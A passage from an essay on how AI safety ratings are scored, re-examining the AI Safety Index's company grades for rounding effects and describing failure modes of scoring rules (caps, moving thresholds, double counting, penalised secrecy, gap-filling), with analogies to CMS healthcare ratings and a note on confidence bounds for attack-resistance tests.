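| OpenAI | C+, C | 2.15 | 2.28 | 2.15 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+, C | 2.15 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+, D- | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Z.ai | F, C- | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F, C- | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
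| xAI | D-, F | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek | F, D- | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F, F | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

At face value, every score falls except Google DeepMind's, and the order changes only where two pairs of companies tie. But the drops may come from rounding. The Future of Life Institute gives decimals only for overall scores, and its table seems to round letters down. It lists 2.66 as a C+, although 2.66 is closer to a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 as a C, although the text calls it a C+. If the domain letters are also rounded down, Anthropic's two grades could average anything from 2.50 to almost 2.85, and its score might not fall. The other seven drops might also disappear.

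The last column gives a rough correction. Anthropic's six domain letters average 2.55, which is 0.11 below its published score. If rounding lowered each domain's grade by 0.11, its two direct grades would average 2.61 before rounding. When every company's grades are corrected the same way, only Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral lose points, and the published order doesn't change.

The Index's ranking therefore seems to depend less on credit for documents than its list of indicators suggests. One reason is that good marks for disclosure partly cancel out very low marks for existential safety, where six of the nine companies got an F. Google DeepMind's overall score falls below its direct average for a similar reason, and no single named defect explains the gap.

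The result also depends on counting risk assessment as direct evidence, which is generous. Companies get credit in that grade for running tests, and the grade rests partly on their own reports. The Index's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. A 20% discount on the risk-assessment grade would lower Google DeepMind to 1.92, level with OpenAI, if the letter grades are taken at face value. Using current harms alone would put Meta at 0.70 and move it from fourth to sixth, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although Meta's D- could represent a score high enough to keep it fourth.

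### How the rule can fail

Diemert and Weber designed their software to check users' formulas against 12 rules about defeaters before it calculates any confidence. A rater can similarly test its own formula before publishing. It could score every developer as if its documents were perfect and confirm that no rating rises by more than 5 points, except those that lose a cap. It could also delete all the tests of one model and confirm that the model becomes unrated. Other faults appear only in real ratings.

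**A cap can be too low.** Suppose a rater caps a model at 50 unless its developer's safety evaluations have been independently reviewed. Developers A and B would probably both get 50, and buyers wouldn't learn that B's model did much better in tests. A cluster of ratings exactly at a cap is the sign of this fault. The rater may be right that no model deserves more than 50, so it should publish the uncapped scores alongside the ratings instead of raising the cap just to spread them out.

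The scoring rule should also avoid moving its thresholds to spread out grades. CMS raises its quality thresholds as nursing homes improve, and Plante Moran's *CMS updates five star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026) warns that some homes may lose a star even though their care hasn't got worse. That may help families choose between homes, but people who see a model's safety grade fall will assume that somebody found a problem.

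A scoring rule can credit the same process twice. Suppose B sets up an incident process and an auditor confirms that it works. The cap no longer applies, so B's rating rises from 70 to 75. If the rater also awards 5 points for the process, B's rating rises to 80, so the process adds 10 points in total, though lacking it lowered the rating by only 5. The AI Safety Index has a similar overlap, because signing safety commitments can help a company in both the information-sharing and safety-frameworks domains.

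A rater can find such overlaps by removing one document at a time and seeing which parts of the score change. Penalties also need to be checked for double counting. For example, if inspectors find the same fault in a nursing home during a routine inspection and a complaint inspection within 15 days of each other, CMS counts it once, at the more serious level.

**The rule may penalise lawful secrecy.** Deductions for silence may be concentrated on subjects that developers have good reason to keep private, such as how they protect model weights. The rater can check this by comparing each developer's public answers with what auditors saw in confidence. If developers with sound defences keep losing points, the rule is penalising discretion. Deductions may also cluster in one country. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they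 have different channels for dealing with their government, so a missing public pledge may be weak evidence of what officials have seen.

CMS applies its hospital safety penalties only to hospitals with at least three safety measures, to avoid penalising them on unreliable data. But if a hospital has no safety measures, patient safety doesn't affect its star rating at all. Such a hospital can still get a high rating, even though CMS changed its method to emphasise patient safety.

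Filling gaps with averages can also make a poor performer look better. If a nursing home has only 12 of the 20 assessments that a quality measure requires, CMS can fill in the other 8 using the state average. If 6 of the 12 residents had a bad outcome and the state average is 25%, the home is scored on a rate of 40% instead of 50%. Under the same rule, a developer with bad results would improve its score by publishing fewer of them.

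A rater can check for this problem by listing its highest ratings with the number of independent tests each is based on. A model that resists 90% of attacks has about a 35% chance of resisting ten in a row, but almost no chance of resisting 100. If a perfect record earns the top grade, lightly tested models will get it too often. The rater can correct for this by basing the score on the 95% upper confidence bound for the attack success rate, which is about 26% if all ten attacks fail and about 3% if all 100 fail.
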